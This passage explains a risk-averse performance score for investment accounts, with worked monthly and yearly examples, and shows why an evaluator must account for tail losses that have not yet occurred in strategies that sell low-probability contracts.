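Here rₜ is the account's return in period t, fₜ is the interest on cash and Δt is the length of a period in years. The number ρ sets how heavily the score penalises risk, and 3 is a common choice. The score is the steady annual growth rate, above interest, that an investor with that dislike of risk would consider as good as the account's actual returns.

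Suppose an account has 11 flat months and doubles in the twelfth, with no interest on cash. Each flat month contributes 1 and the doubled month contributes 2^(−2) = 0.25, so the average is 11.25/12 = 0.9375 and the score is +39%. If the account halves in that month instead, the score is −134%. With 11 flat months, even a huge win can't raise the score above about 52%, so it is a cautious measure for an agent whose return comes from long shots. Like the growth rate, the score has to use the returns of the whole account, since a single total loss makes it minus infinity.

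Each period adds its own term to the average, so a lucky start gives the manager no reason to take more or less risk later. A manager without skill who already holds the benchmark portfolio also can't raise the expected score by trading options at fair prices.

But the score still can't include a loss that hasn't happened. Ten years of selling the 5% contracts without the event would score +5.1% a year, as if the gains were safe. The evaluator has to work out the possible loss from the agent's positions and include it in the score. If each year has a 95% chance of gaining 5.26% and a 5% chance of losing even 90% of the account, the score is −88% a year.
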